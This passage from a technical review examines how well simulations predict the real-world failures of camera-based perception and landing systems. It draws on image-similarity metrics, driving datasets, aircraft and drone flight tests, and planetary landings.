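The first two terms are the average similarity between two real images and between two simulated ones. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a real and a simulated image. If both collections have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Kernel Inception Distance is a version of MMD that uses the Inception features. *When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, unlike FID, it has an estimator that is unbiased for small samples. An unbiased estimate is right only on average, though, and with few images a single result can be far too high or even negative. A developer can gauge this noise by randomly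 splitting the real images in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

Both measures are also insensitive to rare conditions. Suppose the simulated images are perfect except in low sun, which makes up 1% of each collection. The difference between the two overall averages is then a hundredth of the difference between the two low-sun averages. FID's first term and MMD² both square that difference, so they are a ten-thousandth of what the low-sun images alone would give. A developer can calculate the distance separately for each condition, but there may be too few real low-sun images to do this reliably.

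### How well image measures predict errors

*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) rendered one real scene at three levels of realism and found that FID agreed with how realistic people judged the images to be. FID and human judgment are the two weakest checks, and they are much less closely related to a perception system's errors than to each other.

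Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compared 13 image measures with perception errors on simulated images that neural networks had repainted to look real. They used 1,064 matched pairs of real and simulated street scenes for vehicle detection, and 197 pairs from a one-sixteenth-scale car on an indoor track for lane keeping. For each task, they produced six repainted sets of varying quality. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) had a correlation of 0.64 with the lane-keeping error but only 0.24 with the vehicle-detection error. Both correlations are uncertain because FID gives only one value per set.

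Some measures of individual images correlated with vehicle-detection error in the wrong direction. In the three sets repainted by one of the two methods, images whose pixels were closer to the real ones tended to produce larger errors, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. A measure that used only vehicle pixels did better on those sets, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.57 in the right direction. This makes sense because most of a street image is road, sky and buildings, and a repainted image can match those while distorting the cars.

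The same problem occurs with synthetic training images. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) notes that FID and similar measures often correlate weakly or inconsistently with detector accuracy. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) attributes this partly to comparing whole collections at once, which leaves out the number, size and kinds of objects in each image. For a landing camera, the size of the runway in the image is one such property.

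### PASS's scene score

Zhu and colleagues had few suitable real images to compare with those from PASS, their simulator of aircraft approaches. They collected 469 from the LARD dataset and from approach videos on YouTube. For most of these, they did not know the camera settings or the aircraft's position, so they could not match them with simulated images of the same view. They instead devised a score, Sim-to-Real Scene Trustworthiness, to test whether a simulated airport looks more like real airports of its own type than like other types.

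They sorted the real images and 404 simulated ones into coastal, desert, mountain and urban airports. A general-purpose vision network, DINOv2, turned each image into 384 numbers, and a program called UMAP then placed the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. There was one map for the middle of the approach and another for the final, low part. For a simulated image $s$ of type $c$ and a competing type $j$, the score uses the fraction

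$$p_{s,j}=\frac{1}{|R_c|\,|R_j|}\sum_{a\in R_c}\sum_{b\in R_j}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(s,a)<d(s,b)\,\big]$$

where $R_c$ and $R_j$ are the sets of real images of the two types, $d$ is distance on the map, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of comparisons in which the real image of the correct type is closer. If it exceeds one half, the correct type beats the competing one. An image passes if its type beats at least two of the three others, and the score is the share of images that pass.

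In five selected runs of the mapping program, between 90.1% and 94.8% of the images passed. Every image passed in six of the eight combinations of airport type and approach stage. The pass rate was lowest for coastal airports in the middle of the approach, where only 20 of 41 images (48.8%) passed in four of the runs. That is about what chance would give, since an image with a randomly chosen label would beat at least two of three competitors roughly half the time. In the remaining run, 38 of the 41 passed, although only the random start of the mapping had changed.

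Coastal and urban airports often look alike, so Zhu and colleagues also merged them and required each simulated image to match its own type better than either of the other two. The average score over 50 runs was then 98.1%, but this version scored only 307 of the 404 simulated images. The images left out included 61 that mixed desert and coastal features. The researchers consider a score above 90% favourable but say that it is not a safety threshold.

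A high score is weak evidence about failure rates, because the airport's type depends mostly on its surroundings. A landing system needs the runway's edges and corners, which may cover only a few pixels. If PASS drew a convincing mountain valley but made the runway markings too crisp, the image would probably pass the test, and the perception system would find the runway too easily. The comparison is also relative, so a simulated desert can be quite unlike any real desert and still be closer to one than to a city. On the maps, real and simulated images of the same type sometimes formed separate neighbouring clusters. The test also doesn't run a perception system, so it produces no failures to compare.

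### The same scene, real and simulated

To compare errors, a developer needs real and simulated versions of the same scene. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) made such pairs from 500 real street images in which people had labelled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A generative network produced a new image from each set of labels. The researchers had the same perception network label the real and generated images, and compared its scores. The correlation was 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians, so the score on the generated image accounted for about half of the variation in the score on the real one. A correlation also doesn't reflect constant differences, so it would be the same if every generated image scored 0.2 higher.

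*ZYT-World* (2026), a world model for driving, makes a similar comparison by running one fixed detector on generated videos and the matching real ones. High agreement in such a test is encouraging, but most of it comes from easy objects, so it can be high even when the detector misses different objects in each video. If the detector misses 1% of the cars in the real video and a completely different 1% in the generated one, the results still agree on 98% of the cars.

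The Dutch research organisation TNO studied matched scenes in more detail in 2024. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, tested a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8, both trained on real photographs. They used five driving scenes from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, and the copies of those scenes in Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces them frame by frame in a game engine. The results for the large detector were:

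| KITTI scene | Average precision, real / simulated | False detections, real / simulated | Missed vehicles, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 / 0.63 | 3,028 / 913 | 345 / 1,681 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1,099 / 524 | 403 / 473 |
| Intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 / 0.66 | 571 / 211 | 163 / 147 |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 1,022 / 267 | 114 / 89 |
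| Highway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 4,551 / 1,915 | 1,350 / 2,774 |

The team also filmed an intersection in Eindhoven in four conditions and built their own simulation of the intersection. They labelled 60 real frames per condition and generated 1,000 simulated frames, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes.

| Eindhoven condition | Small detector, real / simulated | Large detector, real / simulated |
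|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Rainy day | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Dry night | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.56 |
| Rainy night | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.59 |

Simulation ranked the two detectors correctly every time, with the large one scoring higher in all nine scenes and conditions, both real and simulated. This was an easy comparison, though, between a small and a large model of the same family. Simulation was less reliable for the size of the advantage, which on the rainy night was 0.08 in reality and 0.21 in simulation.

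The simulation got the order of difficulty wrong. Both detectors performed well on a dry night and worst on a rainy night in reality, but in simulation they performed worst on the dry night, and darkness alone caused most of the drop in performance. A developer relying on this simulation would therefore have studied the wrong condition. Fokkinga and colleagues mention a similar mismatch between two larger driving datasets, where detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the simulated ones.

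### Deciding whether a simulation is accurate enough

The TNO team used statistical tests to decide whether real and simulated results differed, but such tests do not show whether a difference matters. For the large detector at the busy intersection, both averages round to 0.50, yet the difference was significant in the test on matched frames. Almost any difference becomes significant with enough frames, and even a large one may not be significant with only a few. It is more useful to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable for the safety argument, and then test whether the actual difference is smaller.

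Some of the difference between the real and simulated columns comes from the labels. Human labellers left many partly hidden cars in KITTI unmarked, so some detections counted as false in the real images were correct. The simulation labelled such cars automatically, even when they were barely visible, so they counted as misses when the detector didn't find them.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a check that needs no labelled real images. Using a vehicle's height in the image as a rough measure of its distance, they compared how the detector's confidence changed with distance in real and simulated scenes. They also compared how detections were distributed over distance. The distributions of detections differed significantly in every scene, including those where the accuracy scores matched closely. In KITTI, this may be partly because the simulated camera pointed slightly too high.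 They concluded that they had not found a way to validate a simulation without real data.

### Equal averages, different failures

On the forest road, the large detector had similar average precision on the real scene (0.86) and the simulated copy (0.88), but it made 1,022 false detections in the real images and only 267 in the simulated ones. Missing labels explain some of the false detections, and the copy also left out many real cars. In one frame, at least five cars are visible in the real image and only three in the simulated one. Average precision in its usual form can hide such a difference in false detections, because extra detections barely lower it if the detector gives them low confidence.

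Rosenzweig and colleagues point out that errors of different kinds can also cancel or add up to the same total. For example, a landing system might fail on 1% of approaches in both reality and simulation, with all the real failures in low sun and all the simulated ones in haze. The rates would match only because of how common low sun and haze were in the test. At a hazier airport, only the simulated rate would rise. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many matched tests pass in both settings, fail in both, or fail in only one.

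### Testing in the simulator that supplied the training images

A network learns any cue that helps it on its training images, including quirks of the rendering software such as a single asphalt texture or unnaturally sharp runway edges. If the developer tests the network in the same software, those cues still work, even at simulated airports absent from the training images, so the simulated failure rate tends to be too low. The image scores in the AVOIDDS collision-avoidance study have this weakness, because the study trained and tested its detectors on images from the same flight simulator.

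Simulation can also make a detector look worse than it is. The TNO detectors, which were trained on real photographs, scored lower in simulation in 14 of the 18 comparisons. This may be partly because the rendered images looked different from their training photographs, and partly because of the differences in labelling. The same simulator could therefore underestimate the performance of one landing system and overestimate that of another, depending on where each system's training images came from.

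The overlap is harder to see with generated images. Rosenzweig and colleagues' image generator and the perception network they tested were both trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities. The correlation of 0.7 might be lower for a network trained on different data. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from any data used to train or calibrate either the driving system or the simulator. For a landing camera, that means reserving some airports entirely for evaluation.

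### What researchers compare

An October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that studies seldom perform the strongest check. Of the 235 studies it covers, 105 concern perception. Of these, 56 deal with cameras, 23 with lidar, 10 with radar, and 16 with several sensors. Combining the survey's tables shows what those 105 studies measured.

| Evidence reported | Perception studies (of 105) |
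|---|---|
| Performance of a perception task or driving system | 69 |
| Image features or quality as the only form of evaluation | 7 |
| Any safety outcome, such as collisions or time to collision | 5 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rates | 3 |

The categories overlap and do not cover every study. Few studies rely on images alone, and most measure performance. But at most three compare test verdicts, and even those may not have run the same tests in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies trace a difference in sensor data through the vehicle's behaviour to a changed verdict. Much better images may not change any verdicts, but a slight timing error can turn a pass into a fail when a vehicle brakes at the last possible moment.

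## Comparing simulation with flight data

Simulations that add errors to the true positions of aircraft are the easiest to check, because engineers can measure the same errors in flight. General Atomics, a US drone manufacturer, did this for the FAA in January 2022 with radar and radio sensors, which are much simpler to model than a camera and a neural network.

### Twenty encounters over North Dakota

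General Atomics Aeronautical Systems' *Final Report for DAA Sensor Model Validation Flight Test* (2022) covers three sensors on a prototype SkyGuardian, a large remotely piloted aircraft. A detect and avoid (DAA) system takes the place of a pilot looking out of the window. An air-to-air radar measured the distance and direction of other aircraft. The second sensor, active surveillance, queried the other aircraft's transponder by radio and timed the reply. The third received ADS-B, a signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Each sensor has an error model that developers use to simulate encounters.

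The team planned 20 encounters with a crewed Mooney light aircraft. Fourteen tested the limits of the radar's horizontal and vertical field of view, four took place in airspace like that around an airport, and two represented longer operations such as loitering. Over two days the pilots attempted 28 runs and completed 20, in about nine hours of flying. They broke off several because the Mooney's crew lost sight of the drone or the wind had shifted the aircraft out of position.

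Both aircraft carried GPS receivers, which supplied the ground truth. The engineers first separated the recordings by encounter and by sensor. They then converted everything to the same frame of reference, since the radar reports directions relative to the drone's nose and GPS reports latitude and longitude. Next they shifted the readings to common times, and finally they subtracted:

$$e_t=z_t-h(x_t)$$

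Here $z_t$ is the sensor's reading at time $t$, $x_t$ contains the true positions of both aircraft and the drone's orientation, $h$ converts $x_t$ into the quantity the sensor measures, and $e_t$ is the sensor's error. The engineers compared the errors from the flights with those the model generates.

| Quantity | Result in flight |
|---|---|
| Altitude error | Standard deviation of 82 feet, against 65 feet in simulation |
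| ADS-B reception | Less reliable than in the model |
| Distance from active surveillance | Average error as modelled, but a larger root-mean-square error |
| Distance and direction from radar | Errors within 1 nautical mile behaved differently from those farther out |

For ADS-B, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems proposed discussing a reception probability of 75% for aircraft like the SkyGuardian. The company also suspected that the active-surveillance software overcorrected for delays. Overcorrecting would make the distance too short while the aircraft approached each other and too long while they separated. Those errors would cancel in the average but not in the root-mean-square error, which fits the result in the table.

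The altitude error was only 17 feet larger than in the model, but a small change in the spread has a large effect on the rare errors. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their frequencies are:

| Altitude error greater than | With the simulated spread | With the spread measured in flight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 12% | 22% | 1.8 |
| 200 feet | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7 |
| 300 feet | 0.0004% | 0.025% | 64 |

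The vertical limit for a near mid-air collision is 100 feet, so errors of this size can decide whether an avoidance manoeuvre works. A simulation with the smaller spread would contain too few of the worst cases.

The measured spread is uncertain. If each encounter counts as one independent measurement, the 20 encounters put the true standard deviation between about 62 and 120 feet, a range that just includes the simulated value. All 20 also involved the same two aircraft. Because part of an altitude error comes from the individual altimeter and its installation, the test gives little information about how the error varies across a fleet.

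General Atomics Aeronautical Systems presents the project as evidence that even a small flight test is valuable, with 20 encounters instead of a million. Each encounter supplies many readings, so 20 can reveal an ordinary error that is too small in the model or an effect that recurs whenever the aircraft are close. But 20 encounters would probably miss a problem that affects one in 50. Even if all 20 were clean, the problem rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test also checked only the errors used as inputs to a simulation and did not check the resulting collision rate.

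The subtraction method also works for a camera, but it needs far more flights. A radar's error depends mainly on a few quantities, such as distance and angle. A neural network's error also depends on what is in the picture, so a spread measured against a clear sky may be useless when the background is a forest.

### A camera that missed aircraft below the horizon

Canadian flight trials show how much the background can matter. Ellis and Jennings (2024), in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, tested a camera system and two radars on a Bell 205 helicopter, which stood in for a drone. Another helicopter and a Harvard, a propeller-driven training aircraft, served as the intruder. Pilots flew 80 intercepts between May 2022 and January 2023, using a purpose-built display that guided both aircraft to the same point at the same time.

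The camera system, Casia X from the company Iris Automation, gave no false alarms. Its missed detections were very unevenly distributed.

| Position of the intruder | Intercepts | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 59 | 2 | 3.4% |
| Below the horizon | 18 | 18 | 100% |

The published total is 22 misses, although the two rows add up to 20. Ellis and Jennings think the manufacturer tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which probably made it worse at detecting aircraft against the ground. The overall miss rate of 26% therefore depends mostly on how many intercepts the crews flew from above. If the intruder were below the horizon in half of real encounters, the same camera would miss about 52% of intruders overall.

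On average, the camera first detected the intruder at 1,103 m, with a standard deviation of 456 m. That gave an average warning of 22 seconds before the predicted collision, with a standard deviation of 14 seconds. At a closing speed of 85 m/s, a detection at 1,100 m leaves 13 seconds, which Ellis and Jennings consider too short for a remote pilot to react and possibly too short even for an automatic manoeuvre. The average detection distances of all three sensors were comparable with the manufacturers' specifications. But a simulation that used the average as a fixed detection distance would be misleading, because it would leave out the dangerous late detections.

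The camera's other errors were also partly systematic. Its estimates of the intruder's direction were off by an average of 0.8° horizontally and 2.2° vertically, perhaps because the software had slightly wrong values for how the camera was mounted. It overestimated the distance to the helicopter by 180 m on average, but the distance to the Harvard by only 35 m. The software sometimes classified the helicopter as a small aeroplane, which may explain the difference.

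The camera model that Serres and colleagues used for their million-encounter simulations has no term for the background, a misaligned camera or a misidentified aircraft. It describes a different and more capable sensor, so the Canadian measurements do not contradict its values, but they show what such a model can leave out. Nobody simulated the Canadian intercepts for comparison. Ellis and Jennings recommend simulating avoidance manoeuvres next, using detection distances measured in flight.

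The trials included deliberate near-collision courses, but none with a low sun behind the intruder, because the pilots had to see each other before they were within 1 nautical mile. This safety rule made the trials possible but excluded a condition in which the camera was likely to do badly. General Atomics' crews had a similar rule, although poor visibility matters less when the sensors under test are radar and radio.

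One radar had connection and configuration problems, and its manufacturer asked for its detailed results to be left out of the public report. The other radar's manufacturer said that several settings had been unsuitable. Iris Automation said that a later version of its camera software detected aircraft much more reliably, but the flights tested the older version, so their failure rates may not apply to the later one.

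### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean's demonstration for the FAA in March 2021 is closer to the landing problem. A Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing flew to some runways that were in the neural network's training data and some that were not.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Result according to the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Worked on all four approaches, apart from brief losses in sharp turns |
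| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Worked around sunset, but locked on later as the light faded |
| Vero Beach 12 Left | None | Worked on two of four approaches |
| Vero Beach 12 Right | None | Worked on all three approaches, despite severe glare |
| Melbourne 9 Left | 4 | Worked on a steep daytime approach, but never engaged in low light at the end of the second flight |

On still images, the network's median error in locating the near end of the runway was about ten times larger on unfamiliar runways. The flights showed no clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar runways, but with only a handful of approaches, a difference could easily go undetected. The two failures at Vero Beach 12 Left had a different cause, since a parallel runway came into view first. Geometry also hides some image errors in the flight results. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that within 1 km of the runway, on a well-aligned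 approach, small errors in the network's outputs barely change the estimated distance, height and glide slope.

The GPS reference measurements were too coarse to confirm how accurate the camera's guidance was close to the ground, where accuracy matters most. On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS path most of the way. At 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, 0.3° on the system's glide-path scale corresponds to about 8 m of height, which is less than the 10 m uncertainty that Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to GPS.

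The report is also inconsistent about the most important kind of failure. According to the main text, the system detected that its uncertainty was high on the sixth and eighth approaches of the first flight and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance on the sixth approach of the second flight, and failed similarly on the eighth. These may be two pairs of events or one pair with the wrong labels. Undetected wrong guidance is far more dangerous than no guidance, so any failure rate must distinguish them. If two of the 18 approaches had wrong guidance, the observed rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 35%. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as 15%.

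Part of the explanation is that the system was flown before its check for unfamiliar images was ready. The check, which should have rejected a false runway, was switched off. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognises the situation in the appendix and gives no guidance. Engineers can test this claim by running the new software on the recorded images, but that open-loop test covers only a known failure and does not show how often the new version would fail on other approaches.

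### What Daedalean's synthetic images left out

Daedalean developed its network with about 200,000 real images and 30,000 synthetic ones, using about 85% of each kind for training. It built the synthetic scenes from aerial photographs, terrain data and its own flight surveys, then added lens and sensor effects. The team put a random selection of the remaining synthetic images in a validation set, separate from the real images, to check the network during development. It did not treat the network's score on this set as a measure of real-world performance.

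The results for locating the near end of the runway support that decision. The right-hand column gives the share of errors within the network's predicted standard deviation, which should be about 68%.

| Validation images | Error at the 95th percentile | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 7.1 pixels | 87% |
| Real, familiar runways | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| Real, unfamiliar runways | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

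Testing on synthetic images underestimated the size of the network's large errors and gave the wrong picture of its confidence. The network's stated uncertainties were too large on synthetic images, so a developer might have reduced them. This would have made the real system more dangerous, because the uncertainties were already far too small on unfamiliar real runways.

Balduzzi and colleagues also simulated whole approaches without images. They calculated the six runway measurements that a perfect network would output at each moment, added random errors, converted the result into an aircraft position and passed it through the smoothing filter. They ran this 20 times for a straight approach and 20 times for a curved one. The filter removed most of the noise and left no large outliers.

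That result is too favourable because the simulation drew a new, independent error for every image. In the real recordings, errors persisted for about three seconds, or 18 images. For a filter that takes the average of $n$ images, the standard deviation of the remaining error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ if errors are independent,}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n}}\ \text{ if they persist}$$

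where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single image and $\tau$ is the correlation time in images. Suppose the height error is 10 m in a single image and the filter averages over 12 seconds, or 72 images. With independent errors, about 1.2 m remains. With $\tau=18$, 5 m remains. The real filter is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it too assumes independent errors.

The simulated errors also came from a favourable selection. The team left out one runway on which the network's errors leaned clearly to one side, because including it would have shifted the simulated glide slope. Averaging does not remove such a shift, which lasts for the whole approach. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and describe the simulation as an illustration of what a complete analysis would do. It is useful as an illustration, but it does not predict what happened in Florida,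 since they simulated none of the 18 approaches they flew.

### Ten landings flown twice

A project with a very small aircraft has the matching runs that the larger projects lack. In *FalconWing*, Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a 150-gram model aeroplane with one analogue camera and no GPS or motion sensors. They rebuilt an indoor arena in 3D from about 2,000 photographs, using Gaussian splatting, and fitted a model of the aeroplane's motion to recordings of human-piloted landings. They then trained a neural network in this simulation to land the aeroplane, without any training in real flight.

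In each of ten real trials, a pilot flew the aeroplane to a point about 20 m from a landing pad 2 m wide and switched on the automatic controller. The researchers estimated the starting position from the camera image and replayed the landing in simulation from there. The table gives the sideways distance between the touchdown point and the centreline.

| Run | Simulated landing | Real landing |
|---|---|---|
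| 1 | 54 cm | 35 cm |
| 2 | 4 cm | 45 cm |
| 3 | 38 cm | Failed |
| 4 | 12 cm | 40 cm |
| 5 | 32 cm | 40 cm |
| 6 | 74 cm | 70 cm |
| 7 | 21 cm | 20 cm |
| 8 | 79 cm | 80 cm |
| 9 | 32 cm | 78 cm |
| 10 | 23 cm | Failed |

All ten simulated landings and eight of the ten real landings succeeded. Miao and colleagues report an average deviation of 41 cm for the real landings, close to the 37 cm in simulation. But they seem to have divided the total for the eight successful landings by ten. Those eight average 51 cm, and the corresponding eight simulated landings average 38.5 cm.

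Agreement on individual runs is moderate, with a correlation of about 0.6 over the eight completed pairs. In four runs, the simulated and real touchdown distances from the centreline differed by no more than 8 cm, but in three others the real aeroplane landed 28 to 46 cm farther out than the simulated one. The simulation did not predict the two real failures, runs 3 and 10. Both landed comfortably on the pad in simulation, closer to the centre than several runs that succeeded in reality.

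The researchers report that both failures began with the aeroplane in a steep nose-down attitude and that the video flickered. The simulated camera images came from a clean reconstruction of the arena, and the paper describes no attempt to reproduce the flicker in the replays. The replays may also have omitted the starting attitude, at least for run 10, where the published starting values show no pitch. If so, the simulated run began from a safer situation than the real one. A paired test requires the same conditions in simulation and in flight, and the conditions that are hardest to measure may be the ones that caused the failure.

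Ten pairs are too few to measure the difference in failure rates. The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and ten simulated landings without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Only two pairs had different outcomes, and even if simulation and reality failed equally often, both differences would be in the same direction half the time. The explanations for the failures are more useful than the rates, because they give the developers two specific things to add to the simulator.

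When a paired landing goes wrong, the cause could be either the images or the simulated motion. *Dream to Fly* (2025) describes a way to test the motion alone. A real drone flew a figure-of-eight course while its controller received images rendered by a simulator. The real and simulated flights were very similar, which suggests the motion model was accurate. The test did not measure how the controller would respond to a real camera, since the drone never used one.

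### One landing on Mars

Space missions often get only one attempt. The Perseverance rover landed in Jezero crater on 18 February 2021, among cliffs, dunes and rocks. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that helped it avoid them. During the descent, the system matched landmarks in its camera images to a map made from orbit and combined the matches with readings from motion sensors. Other software then chose the safest landing point within reach. The mission required the rover to land within 60 m of that point, and it landed 5 m away.

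Engineers had prepared for the Mars 2020 landing with helicopter tests and Monte Carlo simulations. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team divided the permitted 60 m among three sources of error: choosing and locating the target, the growth of position error after the last camera fix, and following the planned path. They set a limit for each using analysis, simulation and hardware tests. Before the landing, their best estimate of the overall accuracy was 33 m. Using data from the descent, they later calculated it to be 8.53 m or better.

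Chen and colleagues see the close match between 8.53 m and 5 m as a sign that the simulations were accurate. The earlier figure of 33 m is a harder test, because the team produced it before they knew the result. The real error was well below 33 m, so the landing provides no evidence that the forecast was too optimistic. But a single small error is consistent with many forecasts, since it could have been a typical result or a lucky one from a system whose usual error is 15 m.

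As a plain success, the landing proves very little about the failure rate. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. The measured distance carries more information, provided we assume how the errors are distributed. Suppose that the north–south and east–west errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of landing more than a distance $r$ from the target is then

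$$P(R>r)=e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ were more than 15.6 m, a landing within 5 m would have had less than a 5% chance. With 15.6 m as the upper limit for $\sigma$, the chance of missing by more than 60 m is at most about 1 in 1,600. This bound depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. If the vision system matched its images to the wrong part of the map, the error could be hundreds of metres, and one good landing gives almost no information about how often that would happen.

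The Mars team had an advantage over the designers of a runway camera, which has to work at many airports for years. The team knew the landing site and the approximate time of day in advance, so their simulations had to be right for only one place in one kind of light.

### A lunar crash and the last flight of Ingenuity

Knowing where a spacecraft will land helps only if the simulations include the terrain on the way there. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 and published its findings a month later. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, the altitude reading rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed so much from the software's prediction that the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending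 slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

ispace had run many landing simulations. It had also changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in 2021, and it concluded that the simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. Better sensor noise would not have revealed the problem. The altitude sensor worked, and the missing element was a cliff. The software's test for faulty readings resembles the consistency checks in camera landing systems. Those checks need simulations in which a surprising measurement is right as well as ones in which it is wrong.

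A different gap between testing and use appeared when NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew over terrain unlike the flat, pebbly ground its navigation system was designed for. The system tracked the helicopter's motion by following surface features in images from a downward-facing camera. NASA planned up to five flights, but Ingenuity made 72. The last, in January 2024, was a short vertical hop over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. NASA's investigation found that about 20 seconds after take-off, the system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter probably hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, and its rotor blades broke.

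If the 71 earlier flights were independent tests, they would put the chance of losing the helicopter below about 4% per flight, but only for the mixture of ground in those flights. The risk was evidently much higher over smooth sand, and even a long record of flights over rougher ground could not reveal it.

### No rare failure rate measured on both sides

More recent work has not closed this gap. Zhu and colleagues, whose landing simulator PASS dates from October 2026, write that testing a defined perception or navigation system in both simulation and flight gives more direct evidence than comparing images, but they compared images themselves. FalconWing and *Dream to Fly*, both from 2025, compare behaviour in small numbers of flights. None of these studies, and none of the older flight tests, measures a rare failure rate both in simulation and in flight. Even a failure rate of 1%, which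 is far too high for a landing system, would take about 1,000 flights to measure to within a third of its value.

| Test | Quantity compared | Sample size | Direction of the discrepancy | Were dangerous conditions flown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Atomics Aeronautical Systems | Sensor errors and signal reception | 20 encounters | Altitude errors larger and ADS-B reception worse in flight | Planned encounters, broken off if the crew lost sight of the drone |
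| Ellis and Jennings, camera | Detection distance against the manufacturer's specification, with no matching simulation | 77 usable intercepts | Average comparable, but with wide variation and no detections below the horizon | Collision courses, but no low sun behind the intruder |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | Errors on synthetic and real images, with no simulation of the flown approaches | About 30,000 synthetic and 200,000 real images, mostly for training; 18 approaches | Errors larger on real images | Glare, dusk and sharp turns, but no fog |
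| Miao and colleagues | Landing success and touchdown position | 10 matched pairs | More failures and wider touchdowns in reality | Two unplanned bad starts with flickering video, indoors |
| *Dream to Fly* | Flight path, with simulated images in both cases | One course | Very little difference | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance from the landing target | 1 landing | Real error smaller than forecast | Yes, at a site with cliffs, dunes and rocks |
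| ispace's first lunar landing | Outcome of the landing | 1 landing | Crash that the simulations had not predicted | Yes, a cliff missing from the simulated route |
| Ingenuity's last flight | Terrain in the design and in use, with no matching simulation | 72 flights | Too few features for the camera to track | Yes, steep and nearly featureless sand |

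## Comparing simulated failures with track and road tests

Most of the paired tests that let researchers count failures both in simulation and in the real world use road vehicles. When a test goes wrong, a car can brake, return to its starting point and try again within minutes, and it can hit a soft dummy without hurting anyone. An aircraft crew has to break off the test early, as some did over North Dakota when they lost sight of the drone. Researchers can also run driving software on a model car in a laboratory, where repeated failures cost little.

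### Failures that recur and failures that stay hidden

Two shares summarise how well a simulator's verdicts match reality. The recurrence share $r$ is the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality. The hidden-failure share $h$ is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality:

$$r=P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{simulated failure}),\qquad h=P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{simulated pass})$$

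A low $r$ means many false alarms. A high $h$ is more dangerous, and since most simulated tests pass, even a small $h$ can account for most real failures. Combined with the simulated failure rate, the two shares give an estimate of the real rate. They also have to be read together, because a high $r$ alone doesn't show that the simulator is useful. If its results were unrelated to real outcomes, a real failure would be equally likely after a simulated pass or a simulated failure, so $r$ and $h$ would be equal. A high $r$ could then just mean that nearly every test was hard enough to fail in reality.

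Studies often report recall, which is easy to confuse with these shares. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested a small rover that a neural network steers from camera images. An automated search designed patches of image noise to disturb the steering, and the researchers tried a selection of them on both the simulated and the physical rover. On the physical rover, 95% of the simulated failures recurred. Recall was 0.67, meaning that simulation had predicted two-thirds of the physical failures. Recall alone doesn't determine $h$, which also depends on how many tests passed in simulation. If simulation misses 33 physical failures, $h$ is 33% when 100 tests passed in simulation but 0.33% when 10,000 did.

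The rover's recurrence share was probably high partly because the researchers supplied the cause of failure themselves. The simulator did not have to reproduce that cause the way it would have to reproduce glare or fog.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

The early reference point for full-size cars is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which repeated simulated cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The researchers used a Lincoln sedan with lidar and cameras, running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo driving software. They built a detailed simulation of the site from lidar scans and photographs.

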